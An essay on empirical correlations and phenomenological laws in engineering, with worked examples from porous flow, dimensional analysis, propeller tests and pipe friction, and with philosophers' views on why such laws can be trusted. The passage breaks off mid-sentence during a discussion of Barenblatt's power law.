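# Empirical correlations and phenomenological laws in engineering: reliable design without an explanation

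## What engineers mean by an empirical correlation

An empirical correlation, in engineering, is a formula that somebody has fitted to measurements and that predicts one quantity from others. (It is not the correlation coefficient of statistics, which measures how closely two quantities vary together.) Engineers size pipes, aircraft and reactors with such formulas, often without knowing why the formulas take the form they do. A water engineer who has to push water through a bed of sand, for instance, can work out the pressure from

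pressure drop per metre of sand = a·v + b·v²

where v is the speed of the flow averaged over the whole cross-section of the bed, and a and b are constants for the particular sand and liquid. Jules Dupuit in France in 1863, and Philipp Forchheimer in Austria in 1901, found that the resistance grows in this quadratic way. Both found it empirically, as Nield notes in an account of flow through porous materials. Neither man derived it from the equations of fluid motion.

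At low speed the second term hardly matters, and the equation reduces to Darcy's law, in which the pressure drop is a·v and doubles when the flow doubles. The constant a is the viscosity of the liquid divided by the permeability of the sand, which engineers estimate from the grain size and the share of the bed that is empty space. For water moving at one millimetre a second through a bed of half-millimetre grains that is 40 per cent empty, the usual estimate is about 4,000 pascals per metre. That means each metre of bed uses up the pressure found under 40 centimetres of water. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscous friction, and Nield puts the limit of Darcy's law at a Reynolds number of about one. Water in this bed reaches that limit at roughly two millimetres a second.

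A correlation's fitted range is the set of conditions that the measurements cover. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same processes dominate, so that one formula can hold. Slow seepage is one regime, in which viscous friction accounts for nearly all the resistance. Faster flow is another, in which the inertia of water flowing around the grains also matters. Extrapolation means using a correlation outside its fitted range. An engineer who has measured only slow seepage and uses Darcy's law at ten centimetres a second will order too small a pump.

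Both the linear and the quadratic formula are phenomenological laws. They relate measurable quantities and leave out the mechanism, which is the parts and processes whose interaction produces the relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a similar account, in which the organization and activities of components explain the behavior of a whole. In the sand bed, the components would be the grains and the water moving through each pore. The engineer with the pump has only the curve, and the hard question is what justifies trusting such a curve beyond the measured range.

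### Power laws and straight lines

Many correlations are power laws, of the form y = a·xᵇ. A simple power law gives the ideal speed of water leaving a hole in a tank as √(2gH), where H is the depth of water above the hole and g is the acceleration of gravity. In metres and seconds, this is 4.43 × H^0.5, so the exponent b is one half.

| Depth H (m) | Jet speed v (m/s) | log₁₀ H | log₁₀ v |
|---|---|---|---|
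| 0.1 | 1.40 | −1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 4.43 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 44.3 | 2 | 1.65 |

The first two columns make a curve on ordinary axes that flattens as the depth grows. In the last two columns, log v rises by 0.5 each time log H rises by 1, so the points lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of y = a·xᵇ gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is the equation of a line with slope b.

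When the points on such a plot look straight, people are tempted to extend the line beyond them, which can lead to large errors. In the sand-bed formula, for example, suppose a and b are both 1 and an experimenter measures only at v = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the two end points misses the middle one by 4 per cent, which most experimenters would put down to scatter. Extended to v = 100, the line gives a pressure drop of about 127, while the formula gives 10,100. The sum of two power laws is not itself a power law, but it is very hard to tell the difference from measurements at low speeds alone.

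### Carnap and Cartwright on two kinds of law

In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics*, Carnap (1966) divided laws into empirical and theoretical ones according to the terms they contain. Empirical laws contain only terms for things that people can perceive or measure fairly simply, such as pressure, temperature, length and electric current. His examples are the gas laws and Ohm's law. Theoretical laws are about things that can't be measured so simply, such as molecules, electrons and fields. Carnap granted that the boundary is a matter of degree. He also insisted that it has nothing to do with how well established a law is, so an engineering correlation may have far better support than a theoretical law.

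Carnap's main illustration is a heated iron bar. Someone notices that the bar expands, tests other iron objects, and then moves on to all metals and all solid bodies. Each law is more general than the last, but all of them are empirical. Generalizing further never produces a law about molecules, because the word "molecule" never appears in the observations. A scientist has to propose the molecular theory as a hypothesis and then add what Carnap called correspondence rules, which link theoretical terms to measurable ones. One such rule makes the temperature of a gas proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The scientist can then derive empirical laws from the theory, including new ones. Carnap thought this was the supreme value of a theory, and it surely is for anyone who has to extrapolate, because a theory can yield a law for conditions that nobody has yet measured.

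In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay in her book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the humbler generalizations of biology and engineering can describe what things really do, while the fundamental laws of physics do not. Her example was two bodies that have both mass and electric charge. The law of gravitation gives one force between them and Coulomb's law gives another, but the force that actually occurs is neither. Inside an atom, the electrical attraction is so much stronger than the gravitational one that the law of gravitation is not even roughly right about the total. A physicist can make the law true by adding "if no other forces are at work", but then it covers only the rare cases that meet this condition and cannot help to explain the others. In her view, fundamental laws therefore have their explanatory power only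 when stated in a form that is not true.

The standard objection is that both forces are present and add up. Cartwright discusses a version by the philosopher Lewis Creary, who separated laws about which influences are present from laws about how they combine. She replied that mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining them. Diffusion and heat flow should come under the transport equations of statistical mechanics, but these are usually too complex to use, and an engineering colleague of hers guessed that 90 per cent of engineering systems lay beyond the methods then available. For diffusion, engineers instead use Fick's law of 1855, which relates the rate of diffusion to the concentration gradient. Cartwright pointed out that Fick's law has the same problem as the law of gravitation. If the temperature also varies through the liquid, the variation can drive a flow of its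 own (the Soret effect), and the law needs an extra term. So phenomenological laws describe real situations well only when the causes at work are the same as during the original measurements.

Hoefer takes the objection further in *For Fundamentalism*. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for the hydrogen atom, and the resulting energy levels match the light hydrogen emits. Nobody can solve it exactly for larger atoms. Hoefer argues that a believer in fundamental laws will think the same law still holds for those atoms and is only obscured by their complexity. This is persuasive for atoms, but it doesn't much help someone designing a heat exchanger, who still has to use the correlation when the equation holds but can't be solved.

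### How hydraulics parted from hydrodynamics

Water runs out of a hole in a tank at a rate well below the area of the hole times the ideal speed. Those who inferred the speed from this rate got only the speed a body would gain by falling half the depth of the water. Newton gave a theoretical proof of the same result in the first edition of the *Principia*, on the principle that the momentum of the issuing water equals the momentum that the weight of the column above the hole would generate. Torricelli's experiments, which others repeated successfully, had given the speed due to the whole depth. According to Whewell, Newton resolved the conflict by noticing that the jet contracts just after it leaves the hole, so the water reaches its full speed but through a section narrower than the hole.

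For one kind of opening, a short tube that projects inward into the tank, we can calculate how much the jet narrows in a few lines of mechanics. *Sprinkler Head Revisited* (2009) fills in the argument, which Richard Feynman had only sketched. Water of density ρ at depth H presses on the area A of the opening with a force ρgHA, and no wall on the far side pushes back. That force must equal the momentum the jet carries away each second, which is ρv² times the area of the jet. Since v² = 2gH, the jet must have exactly half the area of the opening, so the efflux coefficient, the ratio of actual to ideal discharge, is one half.

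The argument fails for a plain hole in the wall. Water flows quickly along the wall towards the hole, which lowers the pressure there, so the simple balance of forces is wrong by an amount that depends on the whole pattern of flow. The coefficient for a sharp-edged hole is nearer 0.6. With a metre of water above a hole of ten square centimetres, the ideal formula gives a flow of 4.4 litres a second, but the actual flow is about 2.7.

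Engineers measured the coefficients for weirs (low dams that water spills over) and many other outlets, and printed them in tables. In *The efflux problem* (2023), the historian Michael Eckert finds that by the twentieth century, textbooks of hydraulics, the engineers' subject, and of hydrodynamics, the mathematicians', had almost nothing in common in their treatment of efflux (flow through an outlet). Turbulence widened the gap. Theorists had extended the equations for an ideal fluid to include friction in the first half of the nineteenth century, but Eckert writes in *The Turbulence Problem* (2019) that around 1900 hydraulic engineers still dealt with the flows that hydrodynamics could not describe. These included flow in pipes and channels, to which the engineers fitted friction formulas.

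Forchheimer, who also studied flow through soil, defended the engineers' side in an encyclopedia of mathematical research. Tomar (2026), in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, quotes the passage from Eckert. Forchheimer wrote that physicists choose their problems, while practical need forces problems on the engineer, and that a theoretically unsatisfactory solution is "still better than none at all" if it proves useful within the limits in which engineers apply it. His defence therefore does not cover extrapolation beyond the fitted range.

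Tomar uses Carnap's tools to argue that engineering theories differ from scientific ones in structure as well as in purpose. The theory of fluid motion, together with the correspondence rules that tie its terms to measurements, implies some empirical laws. Engineers add laws for efflux and turbulent flow, which contain extra observational terms such as discharge coefficients. These terms get their meaning from a measuring procedure and a table of data, and no correspondence rule connects them to the theory. The enlarged collection is logically stronger than the theory alone because it rules out more possible worlds, but each added law rules out only the worlds that break that law. Tomar therefore calls the extra strength ad hoc and says it comes with a loss of theoretical unity.

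This criterion has some merit for the problem of extrapolation. A law of the form "whenever P, then Q" rules out nothing where P fails, so if P includes the tested range, the law gives no guidance beyond it. The criterion is less convincing as a way to tell engineering from science. The coefficient for the inward-projecting tube follows from a momentum balance, while the next one in the same handbook table may rest on measurement alone, and it would be odd to class one as science and the other as engineering. The gas laws also had no connection to molecules for a long time, and nobody classed them as engineering for that reason. Tomar does accept that the gap is a matter of degree and that it is small in fields such as electric circuits.

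### What "without an explanation" can mean

Engineers who rely on a formula "without an explanation" may be in any of three positions, and some give better reason than others to extrapolate beyond the data.

Sometimes nobody knows the mechanism behind an empirical law when engineers start using it. Georg Ohm published his law of electric current in 1827, seventy years before J. J. Thomson identified the electron. During those years, telegraph engineers, relying only on measurement, used Ohm's law to design cables that crossed oceans.

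Physicists have the equations for turbulent flow, but solving them in full detail takes too much computation for most flows of practical size, so engineers use fitted curves instead. The equations still show which quantities can affect the result, and so which ones an experimenter has to vary.

Often, though, physicists know the mechanism and the engineer doesn't need it. Carnap's iron bar is an example. Iron and steel lengthen by about 12 millionths per degree, so a 25-metre rail grows by 12 millimetres when it warms by 40 degrees. A track engineer can take the coefficient from a table and leave the right gap without knowing anything about atoms. The atoms matter to anyone who wants to go well beyond the table. At about 912 °C, the atoms in pure iron rearrange into a denser crystal, and the bar shrinks as it heats. No number of measurements at railway temperatures would have revealed this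 exception to Carnap's generalization that all bodies of iron expand when heated.

### Terms for language models

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that the machine-learning models scientists use closely resemble phenomenological models, since training fits a curve to data for prediction and requires no theory of the subject. On that view, a neural scaling law, a fitted formula for a language model's loss, is a correlation that describes models which are themselves correlations. It relates only a few quantities. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Developers measure training data in tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic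 operations that training takes. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, the same as for guessing at random among eight equally likely tokens.

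## Dimensionless numbers and the transfer from model to full size

Before engineers fit a curve, they usually combine the measured quantities into dimensionless groups, in which all the units cancel. This leaves fewer variables to test and often lets them apply measurements on a small model to a full-size machine. The usual justification is a theorem that the American physicist Edgar Buckingham set out in *On Physically Similar Systems; Illustrations of the Use of Dimensional Equations* (1914). Lord Rayleigh had proposed a "method of dimensions" in 1877. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare course handout, Vaschy (1892) and Riabouchinsky (1911) gave earlier versions of the theorem.

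The theorem applies to any equation that stays true whatever units we measure in. If the equation relates n quantities whose units are built from k independent basic units, we can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups.

### Drag on a sphere

Suppose a smooth sphere moves steadily through a fluid, and the drag force F on it depends only on the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ and the sphere's speed v and diameter d. The table gives the power of each base unit in each quantity.

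| Quantity | Kilograms | Metres | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force F | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Density ρ | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Speed v | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Diameter d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Viscosity μ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Five quantities in three units leave two groups. To find one that contains the force, we multiply F by unknown powers of density, speed and diameter, F·ρᵃ·vᵇ·dᶜ, and require every unit to cancel:

- kilograms: 1 + a = 0, so a = −1
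- seconds: −2 − b = 0, so b = −2
- metres: 1 − 3a + b + c = 0, so c = −2

The dimensionless group for the force is F/(ρv²d²). Engineers multiply it by 8/π, which is the same as dividing the force by ½ρv² and the sphere's frontal area, and call the result the drag coefficient. Making the viscosity μ dimensionless in the same way gives μ/(ρvd), the inverse of the Reynolds number, ρvd/μ. The drag coefficient must therefore be a function of the Reynolds number alone.

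We can see why more easily by taking the sphere's diameter as the unit of length and choosing the units of time and mass so that the speed and the density are also 1. In these units the viscosity is 1 divided by the Reynolds number, and the force is F/(ρv²d²). The equation holds in any units, so it holds in these, where the force can depend only on the viscosity.

Trying every combination of ten settings for each of the four inputs would take 10,000 tests. Plotting a curve of drag coefficient against Reynolds number takes about ten, which an experimenter can run by towing one sphere through one tank of water at ten speeds.

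The results also apply to other sizes and fluids. A 10-centimetre sphere moving through water at one metre a second has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, and so does a one-metre balloon moving through air at 1.5 metres a second. ρv²d² is 0.27 times as large for the balloon, so if the drag on the sphere is 1.85 newtons, the drag on the balloon must be 0.50 newtons. The engineer can work this out without a theory of the flow or even a formula for the curve.

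The balloon is ten times as wide as the sphere in the tank, but its Reynolds number is one that the experimenter has tested. The prediction is therefore within the tested range of the right variable, even though the diameter is not. A tested Reynolds number is a much better reason to trust a fitted relation in untried conditions than some points that lie in a straight line on a graph. It doesn't justify predictions at Reynolds numbers beyond the tests, such as those a few times higher, where the drag on a smooth sphere suddenly falls.

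### What the method assumes

Transferring results from a model to full size requires a complete list of variables, similar shapes and a single regime. Two systems of different size are similar when every relevant dimensionless group, including ratios of lengths, has the same value in both. Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity the dimensionless science* includes surface roughness among the lengths that must be in proportion, so strictly a one-tenth scale model needs a surface one-tenth as rough.

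Which variables belong on the list depends on the flow regime. If we leave out viscosity for the sphere, four quantities in three units give a single group, F/(ρv²d²), which must be constant. Drag would then grow as the square of the speed, which is roughly right for a fairly wide range of fast flows. If we leave out density instead, the single group is F/(μvd), and drag would grow in proportion to the speed, which is right for very slow flows, much as in the sand bed. The algebra works either way, so an engineer has to know from elsewhere which processes dominate.

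Naval engineers learned that a scaling rule can fail when it leaves out a variable. Sterrett's *Models of machines and models of phenomena* discusses the case of William Froude, who towed model hulls in a water tank in the nineteenth century. Under the similarity rule of the time, a ship n times as long as its model, travelling √n times as fast, would meet n³ times the resistance. This rule correctly scales the effects of gravity, and therefore the waves the hull makes, but it ignores viscosity.

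A ship 25 times as long as its model travels five times as fast, and the rule multiplies the model's resistance by 15,625. But the ship's Reynolds number is 125 times as large, and the coefficient of friction falls as the Reynolds number rises. If friction makes up 6 of the 10 newtons on the model, and the ship's coefficient is half the model's, the rule predicts about 156,000 newtons, but the true figure is about 109,000. Froude noticed that resistance was out of proportion on his smaller models, suspected viscosity, and worked out a separate allowance for friction. He couldn't have matched the Reynolds number as well, because in water the model would have had to move 25 times as fast as the ship, while the rule for waves required one-fifth of the ship's speed.

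Testing several sizes can expose this kind of mistake. If the results do not fall on the same curve, either the list of variables is incomplete or the shapes are not similar. Even if the results do fall on one curve, a missing variable may matter at sizes outside the tested range.

### The Stanford propeller tests

In 1917 William Durand and E. P. Lesley began testing air propellers for the US government's aeronautics committee in a new wind tunnel at Stanford University. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* reported results for 48 wooden models, each three feet across. Durand and Lesley varied five features of the shape and made a model for every combination.

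| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Pitch divided by diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, variable |
| Mean blade width divided by radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Blade outline | nearly straight and parallel, curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | flat, cambered |

Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it were screwing through a solid. For each model, the experimenters held the wind roughly steady, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and varied the speed of rotation. They measured thrust and torque and plotted three curves against V/ND, where V is the air speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. This ratio is the number of diameters the propeller advances in each turn. The curves showed efficiency, a thrust coefficient (thrust divided by density × V² × D²) and a torque coefficient (torque divided by density × V²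 × D³).

Durand worked through an example for a designer. An eight-foot propeller has the same shape as model 1, which was three feet across and made of sugar pine. It turns 1,200 times a minute on an airplane flying at 72 miles an hour, 3,000 feet up, so V/ND is 0.66. The designer reads the coefficients at that value off the chart of the model's test results and multiplies back to get a thrust of 347 pounds, a power of 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of 74 per cent.

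Across the grid, efficiency generally rose with pitch, and narrow blades generally did better than wide ones. Blades with a flat driving face were markedly more efficient than cambered ones, but the cambered ones delivered more thrust at a given V/ND. Varying the pitch along the blade made little difference.

Durand acknowledged that the charts rested on many assumptions. He listed about fifteen variables that might affect a propeller, including the stiffness of the wood and the speed of sound in air. For propellers of the same shape and finish, Buckingham's method reduced these to five conditions that a model and its full-size counterpart would have to meet at the same time. One of them, equal Reynolds numbers, requires the smaller propeller to move through the air faster. Another, an equal ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound, requires the same airspeed for both, so only a model as big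 as the original can meet all five conditions.

Durand therefore neglected viscosity, because the flow around a propeller is so turbulent, and compressibility and the bending of the blades, because experiments suggested that their effects were usually small. This left V/ND as the only condition to match. He concluded that the similarity law had to be justified by experience, and asked for more tests on full-size propellers. Tunnel tests had already given the law some support, since four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, produced nearly the same curves. But a size range of 1.6 to 1 is a weak test for a variable whose effect changes only gradually.

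*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports the results of the full-size tests. From May to August 1924, Lesley ran flights at Langley Field in Virginia with five birch propellers, each a little over eight feet across, on a VE-7 biplane. One propeller had a pitch ratio of 0.7 and blades of medium width. Two others differed from it in pitch, and two in blade width. Durand tested 1:2.72 scale models of all five at Stanford, with a model of the middle part of the airplane behind them.

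The crew could not measure thrust directly in flight, so they first measured the airplane's drag by gliding with the propeller turning at a speed that produced almost no thrust. In powered flight they took the thrust as this drag plus the component of the weight along the flight path. They estimated the power from a calibration of the engine on the ground. Neither method was very precise. An error of half a degree in the angle of the path could change the calculated thrust by up to 4 per cent, and the engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power over the season.

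Thrust and power in flight were both 6 to 10 per cent above the model values, averaging about 8 per cent. Efficiency generally agreed within 3 per cent, since it depends on the ratio of thrust to power and the two discrepancies largely cancelled. Durand and Lesley thought the difference too consistent to be accidental, and two separate ways of measuring gave much the same excess, which supports their view.

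They considered three causes. The product of speed and length, and so the Reynolds number, was about eight times as large for the full-size blades as for the models. A formula for the effect on lift would account for roughly the whole 8 per cent. The full-size propellers also met the air at an angle of up to 10 degrees, while the models met it head-on. The model airplane had no tail, but they judged that this mattered very little. The Reynolds number and the angle changed together in the flights, so the flight results do not separate their effects. Still, viscosity, which Durand had left out in 1917, is the most likely single cause. Results from a few later model tests were somewhat closer to those from the flights.

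An error of 8 per cent is tolerable for many purposes, such as choosing the most efficient of several propellers. It matters more when matching a propeller to an engine. At a given V/ND, the power a propeller absorbs grows with the cube of its rotational speed, so an engine of fixed power would turn it about 2.5 per cent more slowly than the charts predict.

### Parameter variation

In a 1979 study of these tests, Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, called the procedure parameter variation. An engineer repeatedly measures a device's performance while systematically changing the features that define it or its operating conditions. Vincenti argued that this gives designers the data they need when they have no adequate theory. Propeller theory existed in 1917, but designers could not rely on it for accurate predictions.

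Dimensional analysis removed size, airspeed and air density as separate variables, but it couldn't remove the pitch ratio or the width ratio, which are already dimensionless. The experimenters had to study those by parameter variation, carving propellers with different values of each. They tested only two blade widths, so they could tell which of the two was better but not what width was best. A designer can fairly safely interpolate between pitch ratios of 0.7 and 0.9, but needs new tests for a four-bladed propeller.

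Vincenti had run a similar program himself, described in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001). Between 1946 and 1948 his group tested 19 related wings in a supersonic wind tunnel in California. A new theory predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part lay well forward. The group built one wing with its thickest part 20 per cent of the way back and another with it 50 per cent back. Contrary to the prediction, the first wing had more drag.

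The theory treated air as having no viscosity. To see the effect of friction, the group coated the wings with a film of mostly glycerin, which dries more slowly in smooth flow than in turbulent flow. Smooth flow covered about three-quarters of the wing with the ridge at the middle, but only about a quarter of the wing with the ridge farther forward. Moving the ridge forward reduced the drag due to pressure but spread the turbulence, which increases friction. Because the theory omitted viscosity, it put the two designs in the wrong order, so even a derivation from a respectable theory can fail the way a scale model can, by leaving out a variable.

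### Does dimensional reasoning explain anything?

Physicists and engineers mostly treat dimensional analysis as a shortcut. The philosopher Marc Lange thinks it can also explain. One example in Lange's *Dimensional Explanations* (2009) is the law that a planet's orbital period grows as the radius of its orbit to the power 3/2. We can derive this from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. But suppose we know only that the period depends on nothing except the two masses, the radius r and the gravitational constant G. The units of G are metres³ per kilogram per second². Only G has units that include seconds, so the period must vary as G to the power −1/2. That brings in metres to the power −3/2, which only r can cancel, so the period varies as r to the power 3/2.

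The units of mass do not affect this result. Lange points out that if gravity had depended on the squares of the two masses, G would have had different units of mass, but the law relating period to radius would have been the same. The derivation from Newton's laws therefore includes details irrelevant to the result, which the dimensional argument leaves out. He compares the Newtonian derivation to explaining that some salt dissolved because it was enchanted salt and somebody put it in water.

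He also argues that dimensional reasoning can explain resemblances between unrelated systems. The speed of a pressure wave in a pipe and that of a wave along a guitar string are both the square root of the ratio of an elasticity to a density. The formulas are alike because the entries for kilograms and seconds in the tables of units are the same in both cases, and these entries are enough to fix the powers of elasticity and density. The two derivations from mechanics have so little in common that comparing them makes the resemblance look like a coincidence.

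Lange discusses the obvious objection that the premise and the conclusion both follow from the deeper laws, so neither explains the other. Newton's laws entail both the period's dependence on only those four quantities and the power of 3/2. They also supply the factor of 2π, which no dimensional argument can. Lange replies that an argument can explain the power without explaining the whole equation, and that the premise about the four quantities identifies exactly the feature of Newton's laws responsible for the power.

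This is a good reply for the planet, where Newton's laws justify the list of variables. Engineers often have to draw up the list from judgment and then test it, and the explanation can be no more secure than the list. It is also incomplete. For the sphere, dimensional reasoning explains why measurements in oil, water and air fall on one curve, but it doesn't explain the curve's height or shape, and anyone extrapolating along the curve needs to know its shape.

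Even the choice of basic units can depend on physical knowledge, as a dispute of 1915 shows. Rayleigh considered a hot body losing heat to a stream of fluid. The rate of loss depends on the size of the body, how much hotter it is than the fluid, and the speed, heat capacity and conductivity of the fluid. Rayleigh gave heat and temperature their own units, so the six quantities had four basic units and reduced to two dimensionless groups, related by a single curve. Riabouchinsky objected that heat and temperature can both be expressed in units of energy, which leaves three basic units and therefore three groups. With ten settings for each input group, an experimenter would then need a hundred tests instead of ten. Rayleigh remarked that it would be a paradox if knowing more about the nature of heat left us worse off.

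Lange sides with Rayleigh. In this idealized flow, heat does not turn into mechanical work, or work into heat, so the conversion factor between them cannot affect the answer. Giving heat its own unit builds that fact into the analysis. If the stream were fast enough for friction to warm it, the conversion factor would matter and the single curve would no longer be enough.

Sterrett is more interested in which conclusions we may draw from a test. She holds that similarity is always relative to some phenomenon. On 17 December 2003, a hundred years after the Wright brothers' first flight, a pilot tried to repeat it at the same place in an exact full-size replica. Every length was right, but the wind was too weak and the machine never left the ground. The organizers said that they had instead reproduced the failed attempt of May 1904 rather well.

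According to Sterrett, anyone who carries a result from one case to another relies on some criterion for which cases are alike, whether the result is the drag on a hull or the best training settings for a neural network. Without one, an experimenter has only a list of separate observations. In the early twentieth century, the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl studied the flow past a sphere in a water tank and concluded that friction matters only in a thin layer near the surface. He could apply this to other bodies and fluids because Osborne Reynolds had already identified the number that makes two such flows comparable.

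A criterion of this kind can be used to extend a result about one phenomenon to other cases with the same values of the dimensionless groups on which that phenomenon depends. The Stanford models matched the full-size propellers in V/ND but not in Reynolds number. Matching V/ND was nearly enough for predicting efficiency, but less so for predicting power.

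## Pipe friction and sphere drag beyond the measured range

Extending a dimensionless curve past its last measured point can lead to errors even when the same processes are still at work, because the formula may have the wrong mathematical form. Friction in smooth pipes is a well-documented example. Errors can also occur because a new process takes over, as in the classic case of drag on a sphere.

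### Blasius's formula

Engineers express the resistance of a pipe as a friction factor,

f = (pressure drop per metre × D) / (½ρV²)

where D is the diameter of the pipe, ρ the density of the fluid and V its average speed. In a long, smooth, round pipe, f depends only on the Reynolds number, Re. In 1913 Heinrich Blasius, who had been one of Prandtl's first doctoral students, put other people's measurements on a single curve and fitted the turbulent part of it with

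f = 0.316 / Re^0.25

Saph and Schoder had supplied much of the data by running water through 15 brass tubes, the narrowest under 3 millimetres across and the widest 53, at Reynolds numbers up to 104,000. Nusselt's experiments with compressed air went up to about 150,000 and agreed with theirs.

Later experimenters measured at higher Re and found that f rose above Blasius's curve once Re passed about 100,000. Lees fitted a new formula to measurements that ended at about 460,000, with a constant term that made f level off at 0.00714. Schiller and Hermann used data up to about two million and made f level off at 0.0054. In *Regularity of Turbulent Flow in Smooth Pipes* (1949), the English translation of a 1932 German report, Nikuradse compared these formulas with his own measurements. Each formula deviated from his data at about the point where the earlier measurements had stopped. He attributed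 this to the earlier workers' having calculated their formulas from measurements alone.

### The logarithmic law

Johann Nikuradse made his measurements at Prandtl's institute in Göttingen in 1928 and 1929, using tubes from 1 to 10 centimetres across. For the fastest flows he drove water out of a tank with compressed air, in runs as short as 45 seconds, and warmed the water to make it less viscous. He reached a Reynolds number of 3.24 million. Good data at such speeds were hard to get. Hermann's first results had been much too high, apparently because the water was rotating in his tube, and he had to repeat the measurements with a device at the entrance to smooth the flow.

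Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán supplied a reason to expect a particular formula. Consider a point at distance y from the wall, far enough away that viscosity has no direct effect and near enough that the width of the pipe doesn't matter. The rate at which the speed U increases with distance can then depend only on y and on the friction velocity u\*, which is the square root of the friction force per unit area of wall divided by the density. Only u\*/y has the right units, so

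dU/dy = u\* / (κy)

where κ is a pure number, now called the von Kármán constant. Integrating this makes U grow as the logarithm of y. Averaging U over the cross-section gives a formula for friction:

1/√f = C₁ log₁₀(Re√f) + C₂

The argument determines the form of the equation but not its two constants, which have to be measured. Prandtl fitted them to Nikuradse's data and got C₁ = 2.0 and C₂ = −0.8.

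Because f is on both sides of the equation, an engineer solves it by guessing a value and checking it. At Re = 10 million, a guess of f = 0.0081 gives √f = 0.09 and Re√f = 900,000. The logarithm of 900,000 is 5.95, so the right-hand side is 11.1, and 1/11.1² is 0.0081, which matches the guess.

Nikuradse thought that a version of the law that used the maximum speed could be extended to any large Reynolds number, because viscosity no longer affected the main flow. He was more cautious about the version for average speed, which he expected "with a certain probability" to hold somewhat beyond his data. He had a better reason to extrapolate than Lees or Schiller, who each had only a fitted curve.

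### What the wrong formula does to a pump

| Re | f from Blasius | f from Prandtl | Blasius is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.0178 | 0.0180 | 1% |
| 10⁶ | 0.0100 | 0.0116 | 14% |
| 10⁷ | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 31% |
| 3.5 × 10⁷ | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 40% |

Blasius's formula is a power law, so f falls by the same 44 per cent with every tenfold increase in Re. Under the logarithmic law, the reduction gets smaller each time. It is 42 per cent between Re = 10,000 and 100,000, which is hard to distinguish from 44 per cent, but only 35 per cent between 100,000 and 1 million, and 30 per cent between 1 million and 10 million.

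Suppose a very smooth pipeline 20 kilometres long and 2.5 metres across is to carry water at 4 metres a second. The Reynolds number is about 10 million. Blasius's formula gives a pressure loss of 360 kilopascals, so the pump has to supply 7.1 megawatts to the water. The logarithmic law gives 519 kilopascals and 10.2 megawatts, both 44 per cent higher. If the installed pump can supply only 360 kilopascals, the flow settles at the speed where friction uses up that pressure, and the pipeline delivers about 18 per cent less water than planned. At a Reynolds number of 35 million, the pump would need about 65 per cent more pressure than Blasius's formula gives.

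### The Princeton Superpipe

Nobody could check the logarithmic law far beyond Nikuradse's range until the 1990s, when a group at Princeton University built the Superpipe. Its test pipe is only 129 millimetres across, but the experimenters filled it with air at up to 187 times atmospheric pressure. Compressing the air that much lowers the ratio of its viscosity to its density more than a hundredfold, which let them reach a Reynolds number of 35 million, about eleven times Nikuradse's highest.

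Zagarola and Smits (1998), in *Mean-flow scaling of turbulent pipe flow*, reported friction more than 5 per cent above Prandtl's law at high Reynolds numbers. McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005), in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, added new measurements and improved the corrections for the pressure instruments. This lowered the friction values at Reynolds numbers above 3 million, by up to 1.6 per cent at 35 million. Compared with the revised values, Prandtl's law was 2 per cent too low at a Reynolds number of 1.8 million and 3 per cent too low at 4 million. Blasius's formula was still accurate to 1.4 per cent at Reynolds numbers below about 98,000, the range he had fitted it to.

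So the logarithmic form was accurate to within a few per cent when extrapolated by about a factor of ten. Prandtl's constants were less reliable, and part of the error already appears at a Reynolds number of 1.8 million, well inside Nikuradse's range. Prandtl had fitted one pair of constants to all the data from a Reynolds number of about 3,000 upwards, although the derivation holds only where viscosity has a negligible effect on the main flow. Nikuradse's friction factors were also more than three times as uncertain as Princeton's, which had an uncertainty of about 1.1 per cent.

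McKeon and colleagues had a neat way of finding where the law really applies. If C₁ and C₂ are true constants, an analyst should get the same values from any part of the data. They therefore fitted the law again and again to different ranges of Reynolds number and watched the value of κ that each fit implied. It settled down only when they left out everything below about 300,000. It also drifted upwards when they included the data above 18 million. Roughness in the pipe might have caused that, but they thought it more likely that their correction for the pressure readings, itself an extrapolated formula, was wrong at those speeds. Between 310,000 and 18 million they obtained

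1/√f = 1.930 log₁₀(Re√f) − 0.537

which fits the data there to within 0.5 per cent. It raises the friction factor for the pipeline above from 0.0081 to 0.0083, and the power from 10.2 to about 10.4 megawatts. A designer's ordinary margin would cover a change of that size.

### A power law or a logarithm?

In 1993 the mathematician Grigory Barenblatt proposed that the speed of the water grows as a power of the distance from the wall, and not as its logarithm. He later developed the idea with Alexandre Chorin. Their disagreement with the standard view was about similarity. The logarithmic law assumes that once the pipe is much wider than the thin layer where viscosity matters, the ratio of the two widths has no further effect on the flow near the wall. Barenblatt assumed that it always has some effect, through an exponent that changes slowly with the Reynolds number. Barenblatt and Prostokishin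 fitted his law to Nikuradse's data and got

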